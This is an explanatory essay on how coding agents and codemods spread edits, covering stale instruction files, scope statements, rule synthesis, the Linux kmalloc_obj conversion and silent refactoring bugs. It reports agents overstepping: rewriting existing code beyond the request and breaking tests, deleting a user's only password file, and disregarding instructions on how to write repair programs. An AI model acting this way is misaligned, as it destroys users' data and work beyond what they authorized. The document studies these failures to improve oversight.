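Sometimes an agent widens a change because of something it has read. Many projects keep an instruction file for agents, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that explains how to build the project and which conventions to follow. These files go out of date when programmers change the code without updating them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified different conventions from those the code consistently used, such as the `print` function instead of a logging library. They then asked two agents to add a feature to each project, without mentioning conventions.

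Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, mostly wrote new code in the outdated style. It pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but left the old code alone. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when Xu and Wu restored them. In one run, the agent had replaced a list of named values called `Column` with plain strings, and the tests could no longer find `Column`.

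One false belief again led to wrong edits in many places, as it did with the meaning of `None` in the invented shop. This time the belief came from a line in a document, even though the agent had code in front of it that contradicted the line. Xu and Wu think the agents trusted the line because the agent software presents the document to the model as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give instructions more weight than tool output so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of them.

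Xu and Wu stopped the rewrites by adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. They told the agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. With this sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, the tests passed in all 160 runs, and the share of style choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%. In this experiment, however, the documentation was always what was outdated. A team that has just written down a new convention and wants agents to update old code to match would need to say so.

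### Stating what the agent may do

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the original study of overeager actions, covers mainly files and commands rather than edits to code. It counts an action as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without the user's explicit or implied authorization. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a running service. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

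One study tested coding agents on 76 scenarios, each written in two versions that differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the passage, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

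Those 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and Qu and colleagues treat the effect as an upper bound. In a larger set of 500, which also varied the wording, the files and several other features, stating the scope more clearly lowered GLM-4.6's rate of overstepping by only 2.6 percentage points. The software around the model made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

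Qu and colleagues see the result mainly as a warning to people who design tests, because an agent looks more careful than it is when it is given the limits in a test. The result is encouraging for users, because they can also tell an agent what the limits are. It is less certain how much this helps with copied code edits, because deleting a stray file is rather different from repeating a fix.

### Wide search, narrow edits

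Letting agents widen a fix makes sense because programmers copy code, so a fault in one place is often present in others, and agents already leave many sites unrepaired. An agent that has just worked out the cause is also well placed to look for the other sites, while someone who returns to the problem next month has to work it out again. The over-editing study gives this view some support. Of the units that weren't needed to pass the tests, 35% gave the program behavior that the developer's patch also had, so a rule against all such changes would have discarded useful work.

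However, 45% of those units changed behavior that the developer had left alone. These figures cover all kinds of extra code, and copied fixes might do better or worse. But they suggest that developers would quite often have decided differently about what an agent adds on its own judgment.

Two cases from *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) help separate the benefits of widening a change from the risks. Qiu and Gill gave Claude Code one helper to review its work and another to criticize the review, which raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 71.6% to 75.2%. In one task, clearing a chart in the plotting library matplotlib also erased the user's choice of which axis labels to hide. Without the helpers, the agent wrote 45 lines in the calling code to restore the choice afterwards, and the patch failed the task's hidden tests. With them, it fixed the cause in about 20 lines,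 one level deeper, in the function that erased the settings, and the patch passed.

The second task was to add an option to the table-writing code in astropy, an astronomy library. Without the helpers, the agent added it in 24 lines and passed. With them, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not dismiss the question. The agent then wrote a new `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and this patch failed. Qiu and Gill attribute the failure to the extra changes. That is plausible, but the failure alone doesn't show which change caused it.

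In the matplotlib case, the agent looked at more code but changed less of it. Widening the scope of a fix helps mostly because the agent looks at more code, while most of the risk comes from editing it. It therefore makes sense to let an agent search without restriction but edit only what the user asked for and list the other sites it finds.

Somebody must read the list before the remaining sites are fixed, and for some faults that delay is serious. If the fault is a security hole, attackers can study the published fix and search for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, so leaving a site until next week may be worse than making a clumsy edit today. In the invented shop, by contrast, a wrong edit does more harm than a missed site. Narrow edits seem the better default, with a person deciding when to make exceptions.

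### Writing the scope down and checking the diff

A scope statement should name the fault, say where the agent may edit, and tell it what to do with related sites. For the invented shop it could read:

> Fix the crash on the price page when a customer has no discount record. Edit only that page's code and its tests. Search for other calls to `get_discount` that have the same fault, and list them with a reason for each, but do not edit them. If the documentation and the existing code disagree, follow the code and report the disagreement.

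"Edit only that page's code" is a better instruction than "keep the change small" because a reviewer can check whether the agent followed it. It also rules out a one-line edit to `get_discount`, which "keep the change small" would allow. General requests for restraint may not do much on large tasks. They worked when Zhu and colleagues tested them on short functions, but they barely helped in a study of whole-repository repairs cited by Goel and colleagues.

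An agent may ignore the statement, so someone still has to compare the diff with it. The quickest check is a script that compares the list of changed files with the places the statement allows. The 240-site edit would fail this check. Someone then has to read the remaining changes. A change expands the scope unless the user requested it or the requested change can't work without it, as with an import of a function that the new code calls.

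If it isn't clear whether an edit is necessary, the reviewer can use Goel and colleagues' method of reverting the edit and rerunning the tests. If the tests fail, the rest of the patch depends on the edit. A pass is less conclusive because the tests may be weak, so the reviewer should then ask which inputs give a different result without the edit.

The agent can do some of this work itself. Goel and colleagues asked 17 of their models to justify every block of their own diffs and drop those they couldn't justify. According to the stricter check, about 66% of the code units they dropped were unneeded, and the removals broke only 1.8% of the patches. But the models found just 36% of the unneeded units. Automatic pruning, which removed any unit if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it, found 67%. But more than half of what it removed was needed, and it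 broke about 11% of the patches. An agent's own audit is an easy way to shorten a diff before a person reads it, but it leaves most of the excess in place.

A change beyond the request may still be a good idea. The reviewer can move it out of the diff and into a separate task with its own description and tests.

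## Choosing between a rewrite rule and separate edits

Suppose the invented shop's programmers read the agent's list and decide that all 228 calls should get the fix. The agent could change `get_discount` itself, which would change every caller's behavior at once. It could edit the calls one by one, reading the surrounding code first. The programmers could also divide the calls among several agents working at the same time. Or an agent could write a codemod, and an ordinary program would then make the edits.

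| | Shared function | One agent, site by site | Several agents | Codemod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Complete | Fairly high | Lower | Complete |
| Attention to context | None | High, if the agent reads it | High, but no agent sees every site | Only what the rule tests |
| What a reviewer reads | A short diff that doesn't show the callers | Every edit | Every edit, perhaps in several styles | The rule and some of its edits |
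| Cost | Lowest | Grows with the number of sites | Grows in the same way, but the work ends sooner | Mostly writing and testing the rule |
| Typical error | Wrong for all callers of some kind | Scattered | Scattered | Wrong at all sites of some kind |

Repairing the shared function is best when every caller needs the same behavior, but 12 of the shop's callers rely on `None`. A compromise is to add a second function, say `discount_or_zero`, and move the 228 callers to it. Those callers still need editing, but later changes to how missing records are handled can be made in one place.

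Several agents finish sooner than one, but their judgments aren't independent. If they run on the same model with the same instructions, they will probably all make the same assumption about `None`. They may still differ in small choices. If one writes `or 0` and another adds an `if` statement, a later search for either form will find only some of the edits. An agent also can't compare its sites with those assigned to another agent, whereas the joint run in the Symfony task compared sites with one another.

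### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A codemod treats similar sites alike, so it breaks all 12 sites with a retry if it makes no exception for them, and none if it has a correct exception. Separate edits are less predictable. If an agent reads each site separately and has a 70% chance of noticing the retry each time (an invented figure), it breaks 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 sites on average, and its chance of getting all 12 right is 0.7^12, or about 1.4%.

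Separate edits therefore do better than a bad rule and worse than a good one. They are also harder to check. After a codemod has run, a reviewer who looks at one of the 12 sites knows what happened at the other 11. After separate edits, a reviewer who looks at five sites would find all five correct about 17% of the time, and even then an average of two of the other seven would be broken. A bad rule is also easier to repair, since somebody can correct it, discard its edits and run it again. But all of this depends on somebody noticing the error, and the bad rule does the most damage if nobody does.

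### Generalizing a rule from two edits

One way to get a rewrite rule is to generalize from existing edits. The usual technique is anti-unification, which *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) defines as computing the most specific generalization of two expressions. It keeps what the two expressions have in common and puts a variable wherever they differ. If the same pair of differing parts appears again, it gets the same variable.

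Take two edits from the invented shop, each with the old line above the new one:

```
price * (1 - get_discount(c))
price * (1 - (get_discount(c) or 0))

fee * (1 - get_discount(buyer))
fee * (1 - (get_discount(buyer) or 0))
```

(The new parentheses matter. Without them Python would subtract before it applied `or`, and the page would still crash.) In the old lines, `price` differs from `fee`, so both become X, and `c` differs from `buyer`, so both become Y. The rest is the same and stays. The new lines differ in the same two places, so X and Y appear there too, and `or 0` stays because both edits added it. The result is this rule:

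```
X * (1 - get_discount(Y))
    becomes  X * (1 - (get_discount(Y) or 0))
```

The rule is correct wherever it matches one of the 228 calls, but it is too narrow. It would miss a call written as `total - total * get_discount(c)`, which also computes a discounted price and crashes on `None`.

The same two edits give a different rule if the comparison covers only the part of each line that changed:

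```
get_discount(Y)  becomes  (get_discount(Y) or 0)
```

This rule is too broad because it matches all 240 calls, including the 12 with a retry. Both edits come from places that needed the fix, so they aren't enough to determine how general the rule should be. An example of a place that should stay unchanged would help more than a third edit of the same kind.

Facebook's Getafix, a tool from the late 2010s, learned rules at several levels of generality from fixes that the company's engineers had made for bugs found by automatic checkers. It anti-unified the most similar edits first and then merged the results step by step, producing a tree with specific rules at the bottom and general ones at the top. For a new bug, it ranked the fixes that these rules suggested, and an engineer decided whether to accept the top-ranked one. That works for one bug at a time, but a codemod for the shop needs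 a rule that is right at 228 sites without anyone approving each edit.

### Nearly 20,000 memory allocations in the Linux kernel

One of the largest recent conversions by a rewrite rule took place in February 2026 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel programmers work mostly in the language C, and their code often requests memory like this:

`ptr = kmalloc(sizeof(*ptr), gfp);`

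Here `sizeof(*ptr)` is the size in bytes of the object that `ptr` will point to, and `gfp` holds flags that control how the kernel finds the memory. `kmalloc` returns a pointer without a type (`void *` in C), which a program may store in almost any pointer variable. If a programmer asks for the size of the wrong object, the compiler therefore doesn't object. Kees Cook, a kernel developer, introduced a replacement:

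`ptr = kmalloc_obj(*ptr, gfp);`

`kmalloc_obj` works out the size from the object's type and returns a pointer of that type, so the compiler can catch a mismatch. On February 9, Cook (2026) asked in *kmalloc_obj branch for v7.0-rc1* for the new functions to be added to the kernel and said a script would then convert "almost 20k callsites". The change covered 8,007 files, adding 19,980 lines and removing 20,838.

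The script is in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-v7.0-rc1'*. It runs on Coccinelle, a tool for rewriting C code, and consists of a list of alternatives that Coccinelle tries in order at each site. The first covers the safest form, in which the size comes from the same variable that receives the memory:

```
- VAR = ALLOC((sizeof(*VAR)), GFP)
+ VAR = ALLOC_OBJ(*VAR, GFP)
```

A minus sign marks code to remove, and a plus sign marks code to add. `VAR`, `ALLOC` and `GFP` are variables, like X and Y above. Many of the alternatives that follow have neither sign and express the rule's preconditions as exceptions. They match allocations that involve integers, text strings or untyped pointers and leave them unchanged, so the more general alternatives further down never apply to those allocations.

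C programmers call single values such as numbers and characters scalars. Cook (2026), in *Replace kmalloc with kmalloc_obj for non-scalar types*, explains that allocations for scalars "need careful case-by-case checking", so the script avoids them. The exclusions were large. A forecast from December 2025, *PATCH v6 0/5*, put the number of old-style allocations at 24,515 before the conversion and 7,682 after it, so the script would have left about 31% of them alone. (The forecast used a simple text search and a slightly earlier version of the change.)

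Because the return value was typed, the compiler checked every converted site that it compiled. Cook had spent the previous four kernel releases fixing the mismatches this exposed. Most were trivial, such as two different types with the same size, but one allocation was too small.

Meanwhile, other developers had begun converting code themselves. On February 19, Carpenter (2026), in *slab: Introduce kmalloc_obj() and family*, reported that patches were already arriving with `kmalloc_obj(ptr, gfp)` instead of `kmalloc_obj(*ptr, gfp)`. Without the asterisk, the code requests only enough memory for a pointer, typically eight bytes, instead of the whole object. Carpenter called this "the obvious bug people will introduce" and suggested redefining the function so that the shorter form would be correct. Cook's script can't omit the asterisk at just one site, because the same line of the rule produces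 every edit of that form. The typed return value also helps, since `kmalloc_obj(ptr, gfp)` returns a pointer to a pointer, and the compiler usually reports a type mismatch when code stores that in `ptr`.

### What went wrong in the conversion

Cook built the converted kernel for 18 processor architectures, according to the merge message (Torvalds, 2026, *Merge tag 'kmalloc_obj-treewide-v7.0-rc1'*). Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, merged the change but soon found a serious problem. On February 21, he examined the machine code that the compiler had produced for one network function and called the problem "definitely a fatal issue" (Torvalds, 2026, *kmalloc_obj treewide refactor for v7.0-rc1*). It was reasonable to suspect the compiler Clang, because Cook had already found a bug in it during the conversion.

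Half an hour later Torvalds found the actual cause, an extra exclamation mark, which means "not" in C. It was in a check behind `kmalloc_flex`, the new function for objects that end in a variable-length array. The check should have refused a request only if the array was too long for its counter. Instead, it refused requests whose length was fine, and `kmalloc_flex` returned no memory. In a reply quoted by Biggers (2026) in the same thread, Cook agreed that the code was wrong but noted that the check matched its own documentation. The check's name, `overflows_flex_counter_type`, meant the opposite of what was documented, and the code that called it was written to match the name.

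The rewrite rule worked as Cook intended. The mistake was in one shared piece of code, which the rule connected to many callers on the same day. Cook explained that the new functions had been in linux-next, the version where developers test upcoming changes together, for the whole development cycle. The conversion was so large that he never sent it by email, though he had put snapshots online for an automatic testing service. So before the conversion, probably very little code called `kmalloc_flex`, and the wrong "not" did no visible harm.

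Torvalds accepted a repair from Cook, but late that night he wrote that the "whole conversion has been a disaster" and that he had nearly reverted all of it. Instead he added a conversion of his own. Most calls passed the same standard flag, `GFP_KERNEL`, so he made it the default and removed it from the calls with text-replacement scripts. He limited the first script to calls on a single line, partly because that made the diff easier to check automatically. He had tried Coccinelle for the longer calls, but it crashed partway through. This time he booted the kernel as well as building it. He wrote that he had enjoyed reading the first few hundred edits, but that it "gets old very quickly" with about 15,000 of them.

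Cook apologized the next morning and supplied a short Coccinelle rule for the calls that Torvalds's scripts had missed. The rule changed another 415 files. Cook built the resulting kernel with two compilers and booted both builds. One more correction followed on February 23, when another developer reported that User-mode Linux, a version of the kernel that runs as an ordinary program, no longer compiled. Two converted allocations there returned pointers whose types differed slightly from those of the variables they were assigned to. Cook replied that he had missed User-mode Linux in his build tests.

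The conversion also left some work for maintainers of older kernels, which lacked the new functions. In July, Biggers (2026) added them to one such version in *Backport object allocation APIs and two fscrypt fixes*, mainly so that later fixes would apply without manual changes. He left out the part with the faulty check.

The faults in this conversion were found within three days because they stopped code from compiling or made a common operation fail. A wide change to C code can be designed so that a wrong edit usually causes a compiler error. The shop's `or 0` makes faults harder to notice because it replaces the `None` that would otherwise have caused a visible crash or a retry.

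### How well models write rules

Cook knew the kernel well and had months to prepare, but a coding agent may have to derive a rule from one fix it has just made. In *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task with 2,207 real edits to Java and Python code. They gave each model the diff of a single edit and asked for a rule in the language of Comby, ast-grep or GritQL, three tools that rewrite code by its structure. Then they ran the rule on the original code and compared the result with the human programmer's version.

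GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models tested. Its ast-grep rules reproduced the programmer's version for 62.5% of single-statement bug fixes in Java, 57.6% of changes from one Python library to another, and 49.4% of larger Java bug fixes. Its GritQL rules did so for 56.4%, 40.1% and 35.4%. These percentages exclude rules that failed to run, which were rare with GritQL but made up 14% to 22% of the ast-grep rules in these three groups. If failed rules count as misses, the two tools are about level on single-statement fixes. The failures often had trivial causes, such as an explanatory comment in a file where the tool doesn't allow one.

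A rule can also produce working code that differs from the programmer's. Allain and colleagues ran the projects' tests on results that differed for two of their six datasets, and in the best case 38 of 212 passed. Most of the other rules had missed part of the edit or made a wrong one.

These scores are for an easy version of the task, because each rule had to work only on the code it came from. To see whether rules would apply elsewhere, Allain and colleagues ran the correct ones on every example in the same dataset and counted the matches. For most bug-fix datasets the median rule matched about once or twice, although some matched more than 20 times. The count doesn't show whether the extra matches were places that needed the change. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, wrote 793 rules that matched repeatedly, and many of them were far too general.

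Allain and colleagues also tried anti-unification without a language model. With no second edit to compare, the algorithm compared the old code with the new code and replaced whatever they shared with variables, so the rules lost the names that would have limited them to the right places. In some datasets, variables made up about 60% of each pattern, compared with at most about 20% for the language models' rules, and the algorithm's rules could match almost any code. The algorithm reproduced at most 36.4% of the edits in any dataset.

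### Letting an agent test its rule

Results improve when an agent can run a rule and revise it. Ramos and colleagues built SPELL, which writes scripts that move Python code from one library to another. A model first generates small programs that use the old library, writes tests for them, and translates them to the new library. Anti-unification turns the differences into draft rules. An agent then combines and corrects these rules over up to ten rounds, running the script and the tests as it goes. For nine pairs of libraries, SPELL produced a working script from 61.6% of the examples on average. MELT, an earlier tool that uses anti-unification without such an agent, did so for 22.9% of the same examples.

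The scripts were less reliable in real projects. Ramos and colleagues picked the most suitable script for each of 18 projects and ran the project's own tests before and after applying it. In ten projects, every test that had passed before still passed. But in pywbem, a library for managing computer systems, 16 rewrites reduced the number of passing tests from 2,499 to zero, and in the physics library QuTiP, 29 rewrites reduced it from 1,585 to 147. Tests usually broke because the script had converted some uses of the old library but missed others that depended on them. SPELL used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better, but a script can still handle only the patterns that appear in its examples.

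*Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measures more directly how well a rule transfers to code its author hasn't seen. When a library changes, many projects that use it can stop compiling for the same reason. Their system, BigBag, has an agent write a small Java program that repairs one of these projects by editing its syntax trees. They tried it on 157 updates with four models and two tree-editing libraries.

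With DeepSeek-v3.2, the agent wrote a program that compiled for 94.3% of the updates, the highest rate in this study, but only 19.6% of those programs repaired the project. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent wrote a program that compiled for only 53.5% of the updates, but 78.6% of those programs worked, which was also the highest rate. Overall, Gemini repaired 66 of the 157 updates (42%) and DeepSeek repaired 29 (18%). Some agents also disregarded their instructions and wrote programs that imported the tree-editing library but made plain text replacements instead of using it. A reviewer would have to read the program to notice this.

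Reyes and colleagues then ran 16 of Gemini's working programs, unchanged, on 129 other projects that the same updates had broken. The programs repaired 43 of them, or 33.3%. In 72 of the 86 failures, the program was too narrow and found nothing to change. In the other 14, it was too broad. All 14 came from one update that required renaming `javax.annotation` to `jakarta.annotation`. The program correctly renamed the annotations that had moved, but it also renamed `@Nullable`, which shares the old prefix but comes from a different library.

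Narrow rules probably dominated because the agent could stop as soon as its own project compiled, and that project didn't show how others used the library. Where projects used a library in the same way, the programs transferred well. Two programs that renamed parts of a validation library repaired 16 of 20 projects. Reyes and colleagues suggest giving the agent several broken projects to start from, or the full list of the library's changes.

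This seems like good advice for an agent that generalizes a fix within one codebase. The agent can take examples from several of the groups it has already sorted, including sites that should stay unchanged, and test the rule on other examples it has set aside. In the transfer test, both kinds of failure were easy to see because the projects didn't compile. In the shop, too narrow a rule would leave old crashes in place, and too broad a rule would disable retries without any error.

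### Google's edits, one file at a time

Code that expresses the same idea in many ways may need more rules than anyone wants to maintain. Ziftci and colleagues gave this reason for using a language model instead of a codemod to move Google's code from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. Thousands of developers had written the code over many years. In one test, a number appeared both in the program and in a database query stored as text, and the model changed both. In another, the system pointed the model to three lines, and the model correctly changed a single starting value on a different line.

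Over twelve months, three developers completed 39 such migrations with 595 code changes. The model produced 214 of the changes (36%) without human edits and 229 (38%) that developers then revised. People wrote the remaining 152 (26%). The model accounted for 69% of the characters edited. The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took, but they had no time records to confirm this and had helped to develop the system, so they may have overestimated the savings.

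Separate edits were unpredictable, as expected. Even at the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable, the same input could produce different edits. Google's system made three attempts at each file and chose at random among those that passed its checks, which ran in order from least to most compute. The checks rejected an edit if it changed only spacing, if the new file was malformed, if the model classified its own change as unnecessary, or if the code failed to build or broke a test. Developers liked being able to retry after a failure, but disliked not knowing how many attempts a file would need. Some edits only reformatted the code or added a comment, and others were irrelevant to the task.

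In the study, separate edits required a set of checks on every file and a person to look at every result. The study had no comparison group that used codemods, so it doesn't show that separate edits were better for this task. The two methods also work well together. A codemod can make the edits that follow a clear rule and list the sites it skipped, and an agent or a person can then read those sites one at a time. Cook's conversion left the scalar allocations for individual checking.

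### Adding a precondition in the shop

The invented shop suits this combination. The agent has already learned that `or 0` is correct wherever the result goes straight into arithmetic and wrong where the code checks for `None`. It can therefore keep the broad rule and add a precondition:

```
replace    get_discount(Y)
with       (get_discount(Y) or 0)
only if    the code does not compare the result with None
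```

The codemod finds 240 calls, edits 228 and lists the 12 it skipped. It can check the precondition with the syntax-tree search that sorted the calls. That search follows a call's result into a variable such as `d`. Established refactoring tools have also had faulty preconditions, so the agent should test this one before running the codemod on the whole codebase. A small test should include at least the original price page, which the codemod should change, and one of the sites with a retry, which it should leave alone.

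The precondition protects only the sites its author thought of. If somebody had written `if not d: retry()`, the code would contain no comparison with `None`, and the codemod would disable that retry. The agent can guard against this by also requiring that the result go straight into arithmetic. Both versions select the same 228 calls today, but with only the exception for `None`, the codemod edits any code that nobody anticipated, whereas with the second requirement it skips that code and reports it. Cook could rely on a list of exceptions because the compiler would catch many mistakes, but the shop has no such protection in Python, so the shop should use the stricter version.

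The second requirement also makes it safe to run the codemod again after programmers have added new calls. Once a call has become `(get_discount(c) or 0)`, its result goes into `or` instead of directly into arithmetic, so the codemod skips it. Without that requirement, a second run would add another `or 0` to all 228 calls.

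## How automated rewrites change behavior unnoticed

The shop's codemod depends on a precondition that somebody worked out by reading code. Refactoring tools have depended on such preconditions for decades, and researchers have spent years looking for cases where the preconditions fail. Widely used editors such as Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans include these tools. When a programmer picks an operation, such as renaming or moving a function, the tool checks the preconditions for that operation and then edits every place it affects.

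### Preconditions that are too weak or too strong

*Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, Soares and Gheyi's summary of Soares's doctoral thesis, describes two ways a precondition can be wrong. If it is too weak, the tool makes a rewrite that changes what the program does, and if it is too strong, the tool refuses a safe one. When a codemod spreads a fix, a precondition that is too weak lets it change code it should leave alone, while one that is too strong makes it miss places where the fix belongs.

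Nobody has a complete list of preconditions even for common operations. *Code Transformation Issues in Move-Instance-Method Refactorings* (Kim, Batory and Gligoric, 2019) lists 20 for moving a function from one part of a Java program to another. Eclipse checked 18 of them, Oracle's JDeveloper 11, IntelliJ IDEA 9 and NetBeans 8. Eclipse had an advantage because the list came largely from its source code. Even 20 checks were not enough, and Kim and colleagues found that all four tools could still change a program's behavior.

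Each added check may also block useful rewrites. Tool developers take this seriously. *Detecting overly strong preconditions in refactoring engines*, by Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues, reports that 32% of the test suites of Eclipse and a research tool called JRRT were concerned with preconditions that are too strong. Differential testing between tools can find these preconditions. If one tool refuses a rewrite that another carries out with no detectable change in behavior, the first tool's precondition is probably too strong.

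### A rename that no longer compiles

The next two examples are in Java, where a class describes a kind of object. Its fields hold the object's data, and its methods are functions that work on that data. A class can extend another class, which means that it inherits the parent's fields and methods. It may also override an inherited method by supplying its own version. Soares, Gheyi and Massoni (2013), in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, a longer article with the same title as the thesis summary, give this program, slightly shortened here:

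```
class A           { int f = 1; }
class B extends A { private int n = 2; }
class C extends B { int m() { return super.f; } }
```

The expression `super.f` refers to the field `f` that `C` inherits. `B` has no such field, so Java uses the one in `A`, and `m` returns 1. If a programmer uses Eclipse 3.7 to rename `n` to `f`, `B` then has its own private `f`, which hides the one in `A`. Code in `C` can't access the private field, so compilation fails with the message "The field B.f is not visible". Eclipse should have checked whether the new name would hide an inherited field that other code still used.

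The programmer sees this error at once and can undo the rename. But the compiler reports it only because the field is private. If the field weren't private, the renamed program would compile and `m` would return 2.

### A moved method that returns 2 instead of 1

The second example, also from Soares and colleagues, compiles both before and after the rewrite:

```
class A { int k() { return 1; } }
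class B extends A {
    int k()    { return 2; }
    int m()    { return super.k(); }
    int test() { return m(); }
}
```

`B` overrides `k`, but `m` calls the parent's version with `super.k()`, so `test` returns 1. A programmer then uses an operation called Pull Up Method to move `m` from `B` to `A`, perhaps so that other classes can share it.

Inside `A`, `super` would refer to the parent of `A`, which has no method `k`, and the program would not compile. Eclipse avoids this by changing the call as it moves the method:

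`int m() { return this.k(); }`

`this` refers to the object on which the method is running, so when `test` runs on an object of class `B`, Java uses the version of `k` in `B`. As a result, `test` now returns 2. Eclipse gives no warning, and the edit prevented the compiler error that would have been the only sign that the move was unsafe.

Soares and Gheyi report that Eclipse had more than 3,000 tests for its refactorings, yet version 4.3 still made this mistake. An early version of JRRT made it too, although its developers had based the tool on formal specifications to avoid such errors. Developers tend to test the preconditions they already know about.

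### Three ways of counting the bugs

Soares and colleagues therefore let a program write the test cases. Their generator, JDolly, produces every possible small Java program within set limits, such as a maximum number of classes and methods. Most of these programs have fewer than 15 lines. A refactoring tool then rewrites each one, and a second program, SafeRefactor, checks the result in three steps:

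1. Compile the rewritten program and report any errors.
2. Find the methods whose names, parameters and other outward features are the same before and after, and generate random tests for them within a time limit.
3. Run those tests on both versions and report any difference.

For the pull-up example, SafeRefactor generated 78 tests in two seconds, and 64 passed before the move but not after it. In the full study, JDolly generated 153,444 programs, about 69% of which compiled before refactoring. The researchers used them to test up to ten refactorings in each of Eclipse, NetBeans and two versions of JRRT. They found 57 bugs that caused compiler errors and 63 that changed behavior.

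A single bug could cause many failures. Eclipse's operation for moving a method down into a subclass produced 1,267 programs that didn't compile, and the researchers traced them all to two bugs. Behavior bugs were harder to fix than compilation bugs. After JRRT's developers worked through the first round of reports, compilation bugs fell from 11 to 1, but behavior bugs fell only from 13 to 10.

Tiny programs full of awkward inheritance are a poor guide to ordinary work. In *Systematic Testing of Refactoring Engines on Real Software Projects*, Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues (2013) applied Eclipse's refactorings at a large number of places in five Java projects, including JUnit and Apache Lucene, and three C projects. Only 1.4% of the refactoring tasks failed in Java and 7.5% in C, and they called the tools relatively reliable, though they still found 77 new bugs for Java and 43 for C. But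 they counted a task as failed only if the tool itself broke down or the resulting code didn't compile, so the pull-up that turned 1 into 2 would have counted as a success.

A third approach is to collect bugs that users have run into. *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 518 bugs that developers had fixed in Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. Of these, 242 caused compiler errors, 106 crashed the tool and 66 silently changed the program's behavior. The rest were mostly smaller problems such as lost comments or wrong warnings.

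Wang and colleagues identified the causes of 326 bugs in Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA by studying the repairs, which they didn't have for NetBeans. In 165 cases, about half, the rewrite itself was wrong. Another 62 bugs came from faulty preconditions, most of which were too weak. In 51 cases the tool incorrectly analyzed how data or control moves through the program, and in 35 it determined the wrong type for a value. The proportions were similar for the 43 bugs in this group that changed behavior, 21 of which came from a wrong rewrite and 9 from a faulty precondition. A tool that correctly decides where to apply a rewrite can therefore still make the wrong edit at a site that needed one.

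| Study | Code tested | What the numbers count | Silent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Tiny generated programs | Separate bugs | Included if a random test exposed them |
| Gligoric and colleagues | Eight real projects | Refactoring tasks that failed | Not included |
| Wang and colleagues | Examples in users' reports | Separate bugs that developers fixed | Included if a user noticed and reported them |

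Behavior changes made up more than half of the bugs in the programs that Soares and colleagues generated (63 of 120), but only 13% of those in users' reports (66 of 518). The shares differ because the researchers deliberately generated programs with overriding and hidden fields and used a tool to look for behavior changes. Users had to notice a changed result and connect it with an earlier refactoring, whereas a compiler error appears straight away. So 13% is probably too low as a share of all refactoring bugs.

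Soares and Gheyi's count of 27,597 rewrites that changed behavior also shouldn't be divided by the number of generated programs, because it covers four tool versions, most of which worked on the same programs. Even SafeRefactor misses some changes. It can't directly test a method whose signature has changed, and in the worst case its tests ran only 54% of the statements in the rewritten programs. None of the three studies shows how often a refactoring silently changes behavior in ordinary code.

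### A short catalogue of silent changes

Silent changes take a limited number of forms. Each pair below shows a line of code before and after a rewrite. Some pairs come from the studies above, and the others are invented. All of them compile, or in Python at least load without an error, so only a test with the right input would reveal the difference.

In name capture, a name comes to refer to something else. Here a programmer renames a parameter without noticing that the function also uses a tax rate called `tax`:

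```
def gross(p): return p * (1 + tax)
def gross(tax): return tax * (1 + tax)
```

Method dispatch is the way a language chooses which version of a method to run, and on which object. The pull-up example went wrong here, as did a case that Wang and colleagues take from an Eclipse bug report:

```
toCall();
foo.toCall();
```

The first line calls the method on a newly created object whose counter is 15. Eclipse added `foo`, which is a different object, and the program printed 5 instead of 15.

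A rewrite can also swallow an exception, the mechanism by which most languages interrupt a program when an operation fails:

```
save(order)
with suppress(Exception): save(order)
```

After this edit, a failure to save the order no longer stops the program, which continues as if the order had been saved. Someone who only wants to stop a crash may easily make this edit.

Evaluation order matters when an expression has a side effect, meaning that it does something besides producing a value. Kim and colleagues show what can happen to a call when a tool moves the method `m` from class `A` to class `B`:

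```
new A().m(new B())
new B().m(new A())
```

The program used to create the `A` object first and now creates the `B` object first. If each new object gets the next number from a shared counter, their numbers are now swapped. In other versions of the same move, the tools omit `new A()` or write it twice, so a side effect may disappear or happen twice.

Default values often go wrong when somebody shortens code. The first line below uses 10 only if `n` is missing, but the second also replaces a limit of 0:

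```
limit = 10 if n is None else n
limit = n or 10
```

Null handling concerns Java's `null`, which corresponds roughly to `None` in Python. Moving a method can turn one of its arguments into the object on which it runs:

```
m(b)
b.m(this)
```

If `m` never used `b`, the first call worked even when `b` was null. The second call crashes when `b` is null, but a test that always supplies a real object won't catch the crash. Of the four tools that Kim and colleagues examined, only Eclipse warned about any such cases.

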